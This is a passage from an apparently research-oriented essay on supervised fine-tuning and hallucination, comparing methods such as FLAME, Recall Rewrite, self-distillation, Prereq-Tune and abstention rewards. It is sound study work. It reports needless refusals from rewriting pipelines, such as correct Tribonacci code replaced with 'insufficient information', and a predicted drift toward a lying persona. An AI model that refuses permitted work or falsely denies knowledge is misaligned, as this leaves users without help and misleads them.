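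Another of their experiments gives some idea of how much guessing remains. In a training set where the model didn't know the answers to half the questions, they replaced the true answers to those questions with "I don't know". With early stopping in both cases, the model trained on true answers got 43% of the test questions right and 57% wrong. The model trained on the relabeled set got about 36% right and 22% wrong, and declined the rest. Training on true answers produced more correct replies, but also more than twice as many false ones.

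### What "I don't know" means when the writer does know

This kind of relabeling may be dishonest. Suppose a developer asks the physicist who could supply the 85% figure to write "I don't know" instead. If the demonstration is the physicist's own statement, it is false. A writer hired to give true answers could reasonably object to writing it, and a reviewer who knew the figure could reasonably reject it.

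The demonstration can also be read as a line written for the model, in which "I" refers to the model that will later say it. In its research on honesty, Anthropic defines a lie as a statement that the model making it believes to be false. By that standard, a model that lacks the figure is honest when it says "I don't know", no matter who wrote the words. The expert answer, "85%", is true of the universe, but stating it flatly implies that the speaker knows it, and this model doesn't.

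Reading "I don't know" as a statement about the model fits the training better, because the SFT loss contains nothing about what the writer knew. But then its truth depends on which model is being trained. It would be honest from Qwen3-4B-Base and false from a larger model that recalls the 85%. People therefore can't check these demonstrations against a textbook or reuse them with other models, as they can with expert answers.

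A misplaced refusal in the training data might also do harm beyond losing an answer. Under Anthropic's persona selection model, training examples influence what sort of character a language model portrays as an assistant. In one of Anthropic's examples, a model has confidential instructions from a developer and is trained to say "I don't know" when a user asks about them. That answer is untrue, and Anthropic predicts that training on it would lead the model to adopt a persona more willing to lie. Anthropic prefers an answer like "I can't say". The same reasoning would apply to a model trained to deny knowing a fact it can recall, though this extends a prediction about confidential instructions and is not a result about factual questions.

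Becker and colleagues' method produced some refusals that are false on either reading. In one case, a user wrote that all pizzas are food and that they had eaten no food that day, then asked whether they had eaten any pizzas. The volunteer correctly answered no. The rewriting model replaced this with "I cannot answer as I have insufficient information", although the process had not marked any claim as unknown.

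The refusal about the Beatles lyric is harder to judge. Qwen3-4B-Base didn't know the right song, so in one sense it did lack the information. But it named the U2 song every time, which suggests it had a firm, mistaken belief. If so, training it to say it has insufficient information teaches it to report a doubt it doesn't have.

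## The case for writing only what the model knows

People who favor matched demonstrations can accept that the refusal about the lyric teaches the model nothing about the Beatles, because they expect SFT to teach the model how to answer with the facts it already has rather than new facts. According to Becker and colleagues, a model learns from its demonstrations when to answer, how much detail to give, and how confidently to state a claim. An expert demonstration teaches these things too, but only along with particular facts, some of which the model may not know.

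*Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from LIMA, a collection of carefully written answers. One answer cites "(Klämbt, 2009)" for the statement that glial cells in the brain migrate. Few models will have seen that paper mentioned often enough to recall it. A model trained on the answer probably won't learn the reference properly, but it can easily learn that a sentence about cell biology may end with a surname and a year, and a model that learned only that would invent citations.

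To supply facts the model doesn't know, Becker and colleagues recommend retrieval, in which a program looks up documents and adds them to the prompt, or continued pretraining, which is further training on large amounts of text before SFT. A developer who wants the model to know the 85% figure for dark matter could add more physics to the pretraining text, test the model again, and leave the figure in the demonstration once the model can recall it.

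Meta took much the same view with Llama 3, on the principle that post-training should make a model "know what it knows". Meta applied this principle to whole questions, whereas the methods that Becker and colleagues compare mostly work on single claims and are meant to keep the rest of the answer.

### The condition a matched demonstration has to meet

Becker and colleagues define matching with sets. Let $P$ be a prompt and $R^*$ the example answer after any rewriting. Let $\mathcal{C}(R^* \mid P)$ be the claims the model must supply from memory to produce that answer, and let $\mathcal{K}(M_{\text{base}})$ be everything the base model knows. The demonstration is matched if

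$$\mathcal{C}(R^* \mid P) \subseteq \mathcal{K}(M_{\text{base}})$$

and a dataset is matched if this holds for every demonstration in it. An answer with nineteen known claims and one unknown claim fails.

The condition doesn't require an answer to be true, so one that credits the Beatles lyric to U2 would meet it. Anyone who also wants matched demonstrations to be true has to check that separately or start from true answers.

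The condition doesn't require answers to be useful either. A refusal makes no factual claims, so it contains none that the model doesn't know, and a dataset of nothing but refusals would meet the condition. Dataset builders therefore also need to keep as much of the original answer as they can. Becker and colleagues instruct the model that rewrites the answers to make the smallest edits that will remove the unknown claims.

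The set $\mathcal{C}(R^* \mid P)$ leaves out anything the prompt already states. A data builder could therefore also keep the 85% by adding a passage to the prompt that contains the figure. The demonstration would then train the model to read the number from a source instead of recalling it. Becker and colleagues did not test this, but it follows from their definition and fits their preference for retrieval.

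### Four methods and what they assume

No one can list everything a model knows, so each method uses an estimate. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) introduced FLAME in *Flame*, and Wu and colleagues introduced UNIT-cut. Becker and colleagues devised the other two methods and compared all four.

| Method | Starting answer | Claims treated as known | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | The base model's own | All of them | A model's own answer contains only what it knows |
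| UNIT-cut | The human writer's | The 75% about which the base model is least uncertain | Confidence in the words reflects knowledge of the fact |
| Evidence Rewrite | The base model's own | Those that Wikipedia supports | A true claim that the model wrote is one it knows |
| Recall Rewrite | The human writer's | Those the base model recalls when questioned | A few short answers are enough to show what it can recall |

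FLAME and Evidence Rewrite replace the human answer only when the prompt calls for factual knowledge. For other prompts, such as a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon, they keep the human answer.

### Why sampling alone lets false claims through

Lin and colleagues built FLAME's demonstrations from about 3,200 OpenAssistant prompts and the base model Llama 2 70B. They first had a fine-tuned version of the model sort the prompts into factual and non-factual ones. For each factual prompt, such as a request for a brief history of coffee, they showed the base model the five most similar prompts in the collection with their human answers, because it had not yet learned to answer questions. They then sampled ten answers from it and trained on those instead of the human answer. They did not check whether the answers were true at this stage.

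A base model writes a plausible continuation of its prompt, so after five detailed, confident answers it will write another, even if it has to guess at the details. When Lin and colleagues gave Llama 2 70B five sample biographies and asked for more, its biographies averaged 15.3 correct facts and 13.5 wrong ones. The 7-billion-parameter version averaged 14.4 correct and 22.0 wrong. Biographies are a hard test because they consist largely of names and dates, but a history of coffee also contains many names and dates.

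Training on such answers does little to remove the errors. Suppose a model trains on answers $y$ drawn from its own probabilities $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ for a prompt $x$. The average push on its parameters is

$$\sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

When a model trains on its own sampled answers, each answer raises its own probability and lowers that of the others, and on average these changes cancel. FLAME still teaches the model something because the five examples are in the prompt when it writes the answers but not when it trains on them. The model learns to answer without examples roughly as it already did with them, as in Meta's context distillation. If the base model gave a wrong date in three answers out of ten, the fine-tuned model will tend to do so about as often. This cancellation is exact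 only in the first training step and with plain sampling, and with just ten samples a common guess can become more common.

Comparing the ten answers would give some evidence about what the model knows. If they give several different dates for the same event, the model is probably guessing. FLAME doesn't make that comparison, which would still miss a mistake as settled as the U2 attribution, because all ten answers would repeat it.

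Sampling can also lose facts that the model knows. If the human answer mentions a fact the base model could recall, but the model happens to write about something else, that fact disappears from the training data.

### Using the model's confidence

UNIT-cut starts from the human answer, so a guess by the base model can't get in. A language model splits the answer into claims, and the researchers then measure how uncertain the base model is about each one. At every token $x$ of a claim, they look at the most likely alternatives the base model could have written there. A second model sorts these alternatives into those that keep the meaning, those that contradict it, and those that would turn the sentence toward something else. The confidence at that token is

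$$c(x) = \frac{\text{probability of alternatives with the same meaning}}{\text{probability of alternatives that keep or contradict the meaning}}$$

and the uncertainty of the whole claim is one minus the product of $c(x)$ over its tokens.

Suppose the base model has reached the point in the dark matter answer where the writer put "85". It gives 0.1 to "85", 0.7 to "27", 0.1 to other percentages, and 0.1 to words that would begin a different kind of statement. Those last words don't count, because a model that hesitates over phrasing may still know the fact. The confidence is then 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. If the model is sure of the other tokens, the claim's uncertainty is about 0.89. (These probabilities are invented for illustration.)

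Wu and colleagues remove the most uncertain quarter of the claims in the dataset, and a language model combines the rest into new answers. If every claim in an answer is uncertain, the new answer is an apology with no information.

Because of its cutoff, UNIT-cut ranks claims rather than measuring what the model knows. It would remove about a quarter of the claims whether the base model knew nearly everything in the dataset or very little. Wu and colleagues say they chose this threshold for simplicity and that others are possible, but a builder would still need some way to decide which claims count as known.

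A model can also be confident in a claim because of the surrounding text rather than its memory. Wu and colleagues give the example of $a = 2 + 2$ and $b = a + 1$. If an answer wrongly states that $a$ is 3 and then that $b$ is 4, the model may have low confidence in the first statement but high confidence in the second, since 4 does follow from 3. They therefore restrict the method to prompts that seek information. Even with these prompts, an early sentence in a human answer could make a later claim easy to predict, even if the model could not have recalled it on its own.

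### Checking the model's own answer

Like FLAME, Evidence Rewrite starts with the base model's own answers, but it adds a fact-check. The base model writes an answer and then a second one about twice as long, because the check will shorten it. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini splits the longer answer into claims and compares each with five Wikipedia passages. If enough claims are supported, it writes a new answer using only those. Otherwise, it writes that it doesn't know.

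The check should catch mistakes the model makes consistently, which repeated sampling cannot. But it shows only that a claim is supported. The method then treats the claim as known because the model wrote it once, so a lucky guess passes. Lucky guesses are probably more common in the longer draft, since the base model is prompted to "include new facts" and will have to make some up if it knows nothing more about the subject. The check can also reject a true claim that the model knows well, if the claim is missing from the five passages.

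### One answer, questioned claim by claim

Like UNIT-cut, Recall Rewrite starts from a human answer, but it tests the base model by asking it questions. In the Beatles example, a user quoted the lyric and asked which song it came from and who wrote it. The volunteer answered that it came from "Dear Prudence" by the Beatles, written by John Lennon.

GPT-5 mini, another OpenAI model, first lists what someone would have to know to give that answer. Its instructions describe a teacher preparing a student for an exam where that answer is correct, so the list can include knowledge the answer requires but doesn't state. UNIT-cut covers only what the answer states.

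For each claim that needs stored knowledge, GPT-5 mini then writes five questions in different wordings. They must make sense without the original conversation and must not give the answer away. The base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, answers each question twice. GPT-5 mini judges whether each of the ten answers supports the claim, contradicts it, or does neither.

| Claim | Support | Contradict | Neither | Result |
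|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lyric appears in "Dear Prudence" | 0 | 10 | 0 | Unknown |
| John Lennon wrote the lyrics of "Dear Prudence" | 0 | 7 | 3 | Unknown |
| "Dear Prudence" is a song performed by the Beatles | 10 | 0 | 0 | Known |

Write $e_j$ for the number of answers to question $j$ that support the claim, and $d_j$ for the number that contradict it. By the default rule, the claim counts as known if it has at least two supported questions and at most two contradicted ones:

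$$\left|\{j : e_j \ge 1\}\right| \ge 2 \quad \text{and} \quad \left|\{j : d_j \ge 1\}\right| \le 2$$

The claim about the lyric fails both tests, because none of the five questions produced a supporting answer and all five produced contradictions. The claim about Lennon also fails both. Its seven contradictions must involve at least four questions, since each question has only two answers. The claim about the Beatles passes, with support on all five questions and no contradictions.

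Finally, GPT-5 mini edits the volunteer's answer, in which the two unknown claims are marked as restricted information that the new version may not state or imply. The only other claim is that "Dear Prudence" is a Beatles song. Naming the song in reply to this user would imply a restricted claim, so GPT-5 mini returns a fixed sentence saying that it cannot answer because it has insufficient information. The base model knows something about the song, but it can't identify the title from the lyric, which is what the user asked for.

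The rule requires more than one supported question because a question that stays too close to the wording of the claim can lead the model to the right answer even if it doesn't know the fact. It allows a couple of contradictions because a question that is too open can have several correct answers, some of which will seem to contradict the claim.

In Becker and colleagues' comparison, Recall Rewrite led to the largest share of true claims and the most refusals. It checks whether the model can recall a claim, but not whether the claim is true. Evidence Rewrite does check for truth, but a claim can pass even if the model doesn't reliably recall it. A builder could run both checks on a human answer, though none of the four methods does.

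### Where the classification goes wrong

The rule counts questions rather than answers, which can produce odd results. A claim with two supporting answers and four contradicting ones will pass if the supporting answers come from two questions and the contradicting ones come from only two. A claim with seven supporting answers and three contradicting ones will fail if each contradicting answer comes from a different question.

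The pipeline lost a date from Polish history this way. A user asked for the capital of Poland in 1640, and the volunteer replied that it was Warsaw, which had become the capital of Poland-Lithuania in 1596. The claim that Warsaw was the capital in 1640 passed. The claim about 1596 added only the year, but all five questions about it asked for both the city and the year. Nine of the ten answers gave 1596, but three named the wrong city (Lwów, Kraków and Lublin), each in reply to a different question, so the pipeline removed the claim.

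This probably happened because the instructions for writing questions require every question to test all parts of a claim. The pipeline kept a nearly identical claim, that the capital moved from Kraków to Warsaw in 1596, with only four supporting answers and no contradictions. The questions about that claim named Kraków as the earlier capital, so the model had less to get wrong. The editor still removed the year from the final answer.

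Cases as clear as Warsaw's are fairly rare. Of the 8,199 removed claims, 392 (4.8%) had support from at least six of their ten answers. A larger group, 19.2% of the removed claims, had no contradicting answers. Some of these may well be unknown to the model, since a vague or irrelevant answer doesn't show knowledge, but others failed only on wording, as the definition of a large language model did.

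These mistakes remove claims the model may know. The opposite mistake, keeping claims the model doesn't know, is harder to find, because a claim that passes due to a leading question looks the same in the results as one the model recalls. Becker and colleagues have indirect evidence that this happens. When they accepted claims with only one supported question, the trained model made a larger share of false claims about real-world entities.

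The editing step adds errors of its own. In the answer containing the definition of a large language model, the editor also deleted a sentence about what ChatGPT can do, although every claim in it had passed. Another user typed the opening line of "What Is Love", and the volunteer asked whether they wanted to know more about the 1993 song by Haddaway. The pipeline marked the title, year and singer as unknown, and the edited reply asks whether the user would like to know more about "the song" without identifying it. In a programming answer, the editor rewrote working code in a different form because of one restricted claim about a feature of the Rust language.

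Sometimes the editor finds a good alternative to keeping or deleting a claim. One volunteer had written that adult groundhogs eat up to a pound of vegetation a day, and concluded that a woodchuck would chuck one pound of wood. The base model contradicted the figure in all ten answers. The editor changed it to "a modest amount" in both places, which preserved the joke. But "a modest amount" is also a claim about groundhogs, and the pipeline never tested whether the model knew it.

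The most drastic edit is a refusal, which the editor made in 302 cases. In 114 of these, the pipeline had removed no more than a quarter of the claims that needed stored knowledge, and 64 of those 114 answers contained code. One user asked for a Python program to generate Tribonacci numbers, a sequence in which each number is the sum of the previous three. The pipeline removed one claim out of 16, that positions in the sequence are non-negative integers. The model's answers had differed on whether to count from zero or one, which is a matter of convention. The code didn't need to change, but the editor replaced it with a refusal.

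Becker and colleagues suggest forbidding the editor to refuse when no claim has been removed. That would prevent only seven of the 302 refusals. The Tribonacci answer would still be lost, because one claim had been removed from it. A builder would therefore also need a rule for how much must be missing before the editor may refuse.

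## The case for keeping true answers and changing the training

The Tribonacci program and the 85% figure for dark matter are both correct. Removing them makes sense only if a model can't train on them without also learning to guess. On the third view, that is true only when the training consists entirely of plain imitation. A developer can instead keep the true answers and change the loss, the order in which the model learns things, the prompt, or the stages that follow SFT.

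### Protecting what the model already knows

Goldberg and Schulman worried that the model would develop a habit of guessing, but Kaplan and colleagues think the main damage is to facts the model already knew, because new facts interfere with similar stored ones.

They tested this by inventing places and assigning each one a real country. Some names combined pieces of real place names, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". They trained a small Qwen model until it could give the country of every invented place, then asked about real places that it had always got right. After a million new facts about name-like places, accuracy on the real ones was 39 points below its peak, whereas a million facts about random identifiers lowered accuracy by at most 4 points.

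If the model had run out of capacity, both sets should have caused similar losses. When the researchers made the names gradually less city-like, using 10,000 facts each time, the loss shrank from 10.3 points to 7.2, 3.8 and finally 2.1. Before fine-tuning, the base model's internal representations of the four kinds of name showed the same order of similarity to real cities.

Their explanation treats the model's memory as a table of scores that it looks up with a vector $k$ for each place. To a first approximation, one training step on "Bergadena is in Greece" changes the score for Greece as the location of Milan by

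$$\Delta s_{\text{Greece}}(\text{Milan}) \approx \eta \, A \, \langle k_{\text{Bergadena}}, k_{\text{Milan}} \rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $A$ depends only on the answers. The last factor measures how much the two vectors overlap. It is large for two city-like names and small for a random identifier. After enough such steps, Greece can overtake Italy.

The remedy is to let the model learn new answers while holding its other predictions in place. Kaplan and colleagues save a frozen copy of the model after one epoch and penalize later drift from the copy's outputs, which they call self-distillation:

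$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\frac{\tau^2}{|M|}\sum_{j \in M} \mathrm{KL}\big(p^{\tau}_{\text{copy},j} \,\|\, p^{\tau}_{\theta,j}\big)$$

$M$ is the set of token positions, and KL measures the difference between two probability distributions and is zero when they agree. The weight $\lambda$ is 1, and the temperature $\tau$ is 0.5, which sharpens both distributions.

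A model can learn a new answer even while the loss holds it near its old ones. For a single token with $\lambda$ and $\tau$ both equal to 1, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities are the average of the training target and the copy's probabilities. Suppose the copy gives 0.1 to "85", the correct answer, 0.7 to "27" and 0.2 to everything else. The loss is then lowest when the model gives 0.55 to "85", 0.35 to "27" and 0.1 to the rest. The correct answer is now the most likely, and the alternatives keep their old proportions to one another.

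In the experiment with 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, self-distillation reduced the drop in accuracy on other known facts from about 15 points to about 2. The model still learned 93.4% of the unknown facts, compared with 94.6% under ordinary SFT. With four methods that limit changes to the weights, accuracy on the other known facts was only 80% to 84%, compared with 91% with self-distillation.

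A developer who doesn't want the model to learn any new facts can freeze most of the network. When Kaplan and colleagues trained only the attention layers, which pass information between tokens, the small model learned the question format but only 1% of the unknown facts. For models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, they had to restrict training further, to just one matrix within each attention layer.

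They also found a drawback to leaving out unknown facts, as a strict matching policy would. Some facts were only weakly known, meaning the model sometimes produced them in random samples but never as its most probable answer. Accuracy on these facts started at about 15% and fell to 4 or 5% when the model trained only on facts it always got right. It stayed near 14% when the training data included unknown facts.

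Self-distillation also worked on the Alpaca instructions, where nobody had sorted the examples into known and unknown. Factual accuracy ended at 85.2%, compared with 79.5% after ordinary SFT, and an automatic judge liked the answers about equally well. But ordinary SFT had reached 86.9% after the third epoch, before falling to 80.3% at the fourth, which is where the judge's preferences would have stopped it. Stopping one epoch sooner would have protected the facts just as well. The advantage of self-distillation is that the developer doesn't have to find the right moment. (The test had only 229 questions, so a difference of one or two points means little.)

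Like Gekhman and colleagues' experiments, all these tests measure only whether a model keeps what it knew. They are good evidence that interference causes forgetting, but they don't show what happens when someone asks about a person the model knows nothing about, such as the archer Maja Jager. A model could keep every old fact and still learn to invent biographies. The penalty might preserve that habit if the model picked it up in the first epoch, before the researchers saved the copy.

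### Teaching the facts before the answering style

*Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning* (Liu, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2024) introduces Prereq-Tune, a method that teaches the model what it needs to know for a demonstration, rather than cutting the demonstration down to what the model already knows, as matching does. Prereq-Tune uses LoRA modules, small sets of extra weights that a developer can train, freeze or remove without changing the rest of the model.

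A knowledge module first trains on the facts that the demonstrations need. The developer then freezes it and trains a skill module on the demonstrations themselves. With $\theta_0$ for the base model's weights and $\Delta$ for each module, the two steps are

$$\min_{\Delta_{\text{know}}} \mathcal{L}(\theta_0 + \Delta_{\text{know}};\, D_{\text{know}})$$

$$\min_{\Delta_{\text{skill}}} \mathcal{L}(\theta_0 + \Delta_{\text{know}} + \Delta_{\text{skill}};\, D_{\text{task}})$$

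For the dark matter answer, $D_{\text{know}}$ would contain several paraphrases of the 85% claim, so that the knowledge module learns the fact rather than one particular wording. When the skill module then trains on the volunteer's answer, the figure is already in the model's memory, so the loss does not reward guessing. The developer then removes the knowledge module, and the finished model runs on $\theta_0 + \Delta_{\text{skill}}$.

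Because the facts are temporary, they don't have to be real. Liu and colleagues invent a person, Avery Linwood, and train one knowledge module on her birth year and another on her birthplace. The request for her biography is the same in both cases, but the target answer contains only the fact in the attached module. The skill module can't fit both answers by memorizing either one, so it has to learn to use whatever the model has stored.

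With invented facts, the developer also doesn't have to estimate what a model knows. The base model cannot have learned anything about Avery Linwood, so the developer decides what the model knows by choosing which facts to teach. If a fact appears in too few paraphrases for the model to learn it, or in none, the developer can use "I don't know" as the demonstrated answer and be sure it matches the model's knowledge.

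Liu and colleagues report that Prereq-Tune beat existing methods on biographies, medical answers and short factual questions. Its weak point is that the skill module trains with a knowledge module that is later removed, so it could have learned to draw on the added facts rather than those from pretraining. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this gap and say their experiments show that the skill carries over. Those tasks mostly require facts about one named thing, which are easy to list in advance. It would be harder to list the facts needed for an OpenAssistant answer that mixes advice, code and history.

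Removing the module also removes the 85%, so the expert's fact helps the training but never reaches the user unless the base model already knew it.

### Softening the signal on risky words

Xu, Zheng and Song (2026), in *PRISM*, leave the order of training alone and reduce the pressure on individual words. They have software mark the words in each answer that state facts, and give every sentence a risk score $r$ from 0 to 1 according to how weakly supported it is. A sentence that depends on an earlier one inherits the earlier sentence's risk if that is higher. On the marked words, they add a penalty for being too sure of the target:

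$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda \cdot \operatorname{average}\big[-r \log(1 - p)\big]$$

Here $p$ is the model's probability for the target word. SFT pushes that word's score up by $1 - p$, and the penalty pushes it down by $\lambda r p$. If we ignore the averaging over words, the two pushes balance at

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + \lambda r}$$

With the researchers' preferred $\lambda$ of 0.1 and a risk of 0.5, that is about 0.95. The model can still learn the word, but the training does not push it all the way to certainty.

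The penalty applies only if the target is already the model's first choice and would remain so after its probability is multiplied by $1 - r$. Oddly, this means the penalty skips the sentences rated riskiest, because at the maximum risk of $r = 1$ the multiplication leaves the target with zero probability.

PRISM's gains were small. Its average score across three factual tests was higher than ordinary SFT's by 0.5, 2.8 and 1.4 points on the three base models. On the model with the smallest gain, two of the four penalty strengths that Xu and colleagues tried scored below ordinary SFT. Two of the tests supplied the model with five retrieved passages per question, and the third checked whether answers agreed with a given text, so none of them measures recall from memory alone.

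PRISM's risk score also doesn't measure whether the model knows a claim. The 85% figure is well supported, so its risk score should be low, and PRISM would train the model on it almost as strongly as ordinary SFT does. A builder could replace the risk score with an estimate of whether the model knows the claim, but would then have to question the base model, as matching requires.

### Putting the facts in the prompt

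The model can learn $P(a \mid h)$ directly if the prompt contains the fact $h$, which it would otherwise have to guess. For the dark matter question, the builder would put the volunteer's source in the prompt and keep the answer as it is. The demonstration then trains the model to read a figure from a text.

This works in theory if the prompt contains everything the writer used. Suppose the source gives the 85% figure, but the writer adds from memory the year an astronomer first proposed dark matter. The model has to guess that year, and training still rewards the guess. The loss doesn't show that the year was missing from the prompt, and the answer reads as though all of it came from the source.

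A builder can look for such gaps beforehand by comparing the answer with the passage, which is much easier than finding out what a base model knows. Becker and colleagues cite some evidence that this helps. In work by Thulke and others, removing demonstrations that were unfaithful to their retrieved passages made the trained model more faithful to the passages it was given.

Another option is to describe the state of the model's knowledge in the prompt instead of supplying the fact itself. *FAITH* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) samples six answers to each question from the model. It counts the model as having the knowledge if any answer is right, and as honest if all six agree in meaning. Qwen3-4B-Base's repeated 27% would count as honest but lacking the knowledge. *FAITH* then adds this description to the question in words and trains the model to give the true reference answer.

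The true answer stays in the data, and a description in the prompt marks whether the model knows it. But the model is still trained to give answers it doesn't know, so this step alone teaches it to guess when the prompt marks the answer as unknown. Dong and colleagues therefore train a second model to correct the first one's answers using three retrieved Wikipedia passages. They also need a third model to predict the description for new questions, since users won't supply one.

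With Llama 3 8B, FAITH correctly answered 74% of the questions it counted as known, and 68% on a dataset it had not trained on. FAITH also uses reinforcement learning, so these figures don't show how much the fuller prompts contributed.

Demonstrations with sources attached are most useful for a product that retrieves sources before it answers. If a user asks about dark matter and the product retrieves nothing, the model has to rely on memory, and it has had little training in judging whether its memory is good enough.

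### Rewarding the model for knowing when to answer

On-policy training works on answers that the model itself has just produced, and scores them with a reward. The expert's answer can then serve as an answer key instead of a text to imitate. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a refusal earns 0, and an error costs $c$. If the model has probability $p$ of being right, answering earns on average

$$p - c(1 - p)$$

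This is better than the zero for refusing when

$$p > \frac{c}{1 + c}$$

If the penalty for a wrong answer is $c = 1$, the model should answer when it is more likely to be right than wrong, and if $c = 3$, it should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. A developer can also choose a confidence threshold $t$ and set $c = t/(1-t)$, so a 90% threshold requires a penalty of 9. If there is no penalty for errors, guessing is always at least as good as refusing.

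In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on theoretical work with Adam Kalai of OpenAI and his colleagues, Vempala recommends this kind of scoring. He says current evaluations give "I don't know" the same score as an error, so a model never scores higher by abstaining than by guessing. He would let the required confidence vary with context, so a medical assistant could have a higher threshold than a quiz game.

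Kang and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2 7B with trivia and multiple-choice questions. In one version, a correct answer earned 2 points, an error lost 3, and a refusal scored 0, so answering was better than refusing only when the model had more than a 60% chance of being right. In a second version, refusing also lost 3 points, which made guessing the better choice however little the model knew. As questions became less familiar, the model trained on the first version refused more often, while the model trained on the second made more random guesses. The questions were the same for both models, so the difference came from the reward.

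Training with a reward doesn't require anyone to write refusals or decide beforehand which questions should get one. But the reward has to distinguish refusals from errors, and this is easy to get wrong. FAITH gives one point for a correct answer, then adds a bonus or penalty, from +2 to −2, that depends on the model's knowledge of the question. This adjustment is the same for every answer to a given question, so under the published formula a refusal and a wrong guess earn the same reward. The reward alone therefore gives the model no reason to refuse.

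On-policy training also has little power to teach missing facts, because it can reinforce only what the model produces. Qwen3-4B-Base never gave the 85% in ten attempts. With a suitable penalty, it would probably learn to stop saying 27%, but it would rarely produce the correct figure for the reward to favor. (A developer can get around this by having a stronger model score or correct the answers.)

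### When the reward model doesn't know either

An answer key is enough to score trivia, but scoring a whole biography means checking dozens of claims. Developers often use a reward model to do this, but it can lack the same facts as the model it scores. Kang and colleagues show that the reward model then defaults, like any other fine-tuned model, to whatever its unfamiliar training examples had in common. It rated unfamiliar answers as correct when all of those examples were correct answers, and as wrong when all of them were wrong.

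A reward model does more harm by overrating a false claim than by underrating a true one. Overrating a false claim teaches the language model, through reinforcement learning, to make more claims like it, while underrating a true claim only teaches it to leave that claim out.

Kang and colleagues therefore tried to make their reward model err toward low scores. They had Llama 2 7B write biographies and plot summaries, scored each one with an automatic fact-checker at +2 per true fact and −3 per false one, and trained a reward model, also based on Llama 2 7B, on the scored texts. Llama's answers were mostly wrong on subjects it knew little about, so the reward model learned to score unfamiliar material low. For comparison, they trained another reward model on answers from GPT-3.5, which included true facts that Llama didn't know. Unlike the first, this model greatly overrated answers about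 unfamiliar subjects.

Reinforcement learning with the cautious reward model produced far fewer false facts than either SFT alone or training with the other reward model. It produced at least as many true facts as SFT alone, and about as many as training with the other reward model. For Llama 2, Meta built the reward model from a checkpoint of the chat model as a precaution. The reinforcement learning results suggest that the answers used to train the reward model should also come from the chat model.

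After training with the cautious reward, the model gives answers much like matched demonstrations. Asked about *The Whales of August*, the SFT model set the film in the "fictional town of Eastport, Maine" and named the actresses. The model trained with the cautious reward wrote only that two elderly sisters live together in Maine. The researchers got this shorter answer without editing any demonstrations, but they had to fact-check a set of the model's own answers, and they tested the method only on biographies and plots.

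### How much of the habit later training removes

Becker and colleagues provide a rare comparison of the same model after each stage of a full training process. They asked OLMo 3 7B for 500 biographies at each of three public checkpoints, taken after SFT, after direct preference optimization (DPO) and after reinforcement learning. DPO trains on pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. The reinforcement learning stage uses rewards that a program can verify. The last two columns below are calculated from their totals.

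| Checkpoint | Refusals | Claims supported | Supported claims per biography written | Unsupported claims per biography written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 9 | 30.7% | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| After DPO | 200 | 45.7% | 17.4 | 20.7 |
| After reinforcement learning | 229 | 51.8% | 17.9 | 16.7 |

The share of supported claims rose by 21 points. About 15 of those points, and most of the new refusals, came from DPO, before reinforcement learning began. The refusals probably explain much of the improvement, since a model that declines to write about obscure people is left with people it can describe more accurately. When the model did write a biography, it made about as many unsupported claims after DPO as before. Reinforcement learning reduced that number, but only to nearly 17 per biography.

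On the broader set of 500 real-world entities, the later stages made almost no difference: the supported share went from 77.9% after SFT to 76.6% and then 78.5%. Becker and colleagues' matched version of the OpenAssistant data, used for SFT alone on the same base model, reached 82.7% on that set. On biographies it reached 47.3%, below the final OLMo checkpoint. The official checkpoints used different and more extensive training data, which confounds the comparison between matching and later training.

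None of these experiments shows later training fully removing a habit of guessing learned from demonstrations. Vempala sees no reason in principle why post-training couldn't eliminate hallucination, but refusing every question would also do that. Kang and colleagues found that rewards can change what a model does when it doesn't know the answer, but they did not compare models first trained on different kinds of demonstrations.

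A direct test would be to fine-tune one copy of a base model on expert demonstrations and another on matched ones, then give both the same reinforcement learning. If the two copies then fabricated equally often at the same level of detail, a developer who already planned to use that reinforcement learning could keep the expert demonstrations and skip the matching. If the matched copy still fabricated less often, the choice of demonstrations would matter even after reinforcement learning. Becker and colleagues did not run this test, and they leave open whether matching and later training together reduce fabrication more than either does alone.

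## Whether it matters more that examples are true or that they are familiar

A reader of Goldberg's essay, eminorhan, raised an early objection to Schulman's argument based on the InstructGPT chart, in which SFT models fabricate least. The reader noted that Schulman had co-written the InstructGPT paper and asked for experimental evidence to explain the discrepancy.

### What the InstructGPT chart measured

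The values behind the chart appear in OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, the blog post that announced the models, and they show that eminorhan read it correctly. Human raters found made-up information in 41.4% of the base model's answers, 7.8% of the SFT models' and 17.2% of InstructGPT's.

But Ouyang and colleagues counted fabrication only on closed-domain tasks such as summarization, where the prompt supplies the facts. One of their sample prompts asks for a shopping list based on a recipe for stuffed zucchini. The only ingredient amount in the recipe is half a cup of cheese. The contractor's demonstration lists the ingredients without amounts, while InstructGPT's list includes a pound of ground beef and eight ounces of mushrooms. The chart measures fabrications like these, which a model can avoid without knowing anything about cooking. A demonstration like the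 contractor's teaches a model to stay within the text it is given. Schulman's argument is about questions a model has to answer from memory, so the chart can't refute it.

The blog post also reports results on TruthfulQA, which does test answers from memory. The base model scored 0.224, the SFT models 0.206 and InstructGPT 0.413, where higher is better. Schulman would predict roughly this order, but the results support him only weakly, because TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions rather than obscure facts, and Ouyang and colleagues describe the improvement over the base model as small.

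The rates of 7.8% and 17.2%, which combine all the model sizes, are hard to reconcile with the other reader's reply that SFT's lead over InstructGPT was slight and held only for the largest model. A slight lead at one size could not produce a gap that wide unless the sizes contributed very unequal numbers of answers.

### More accurate text, less accurate model

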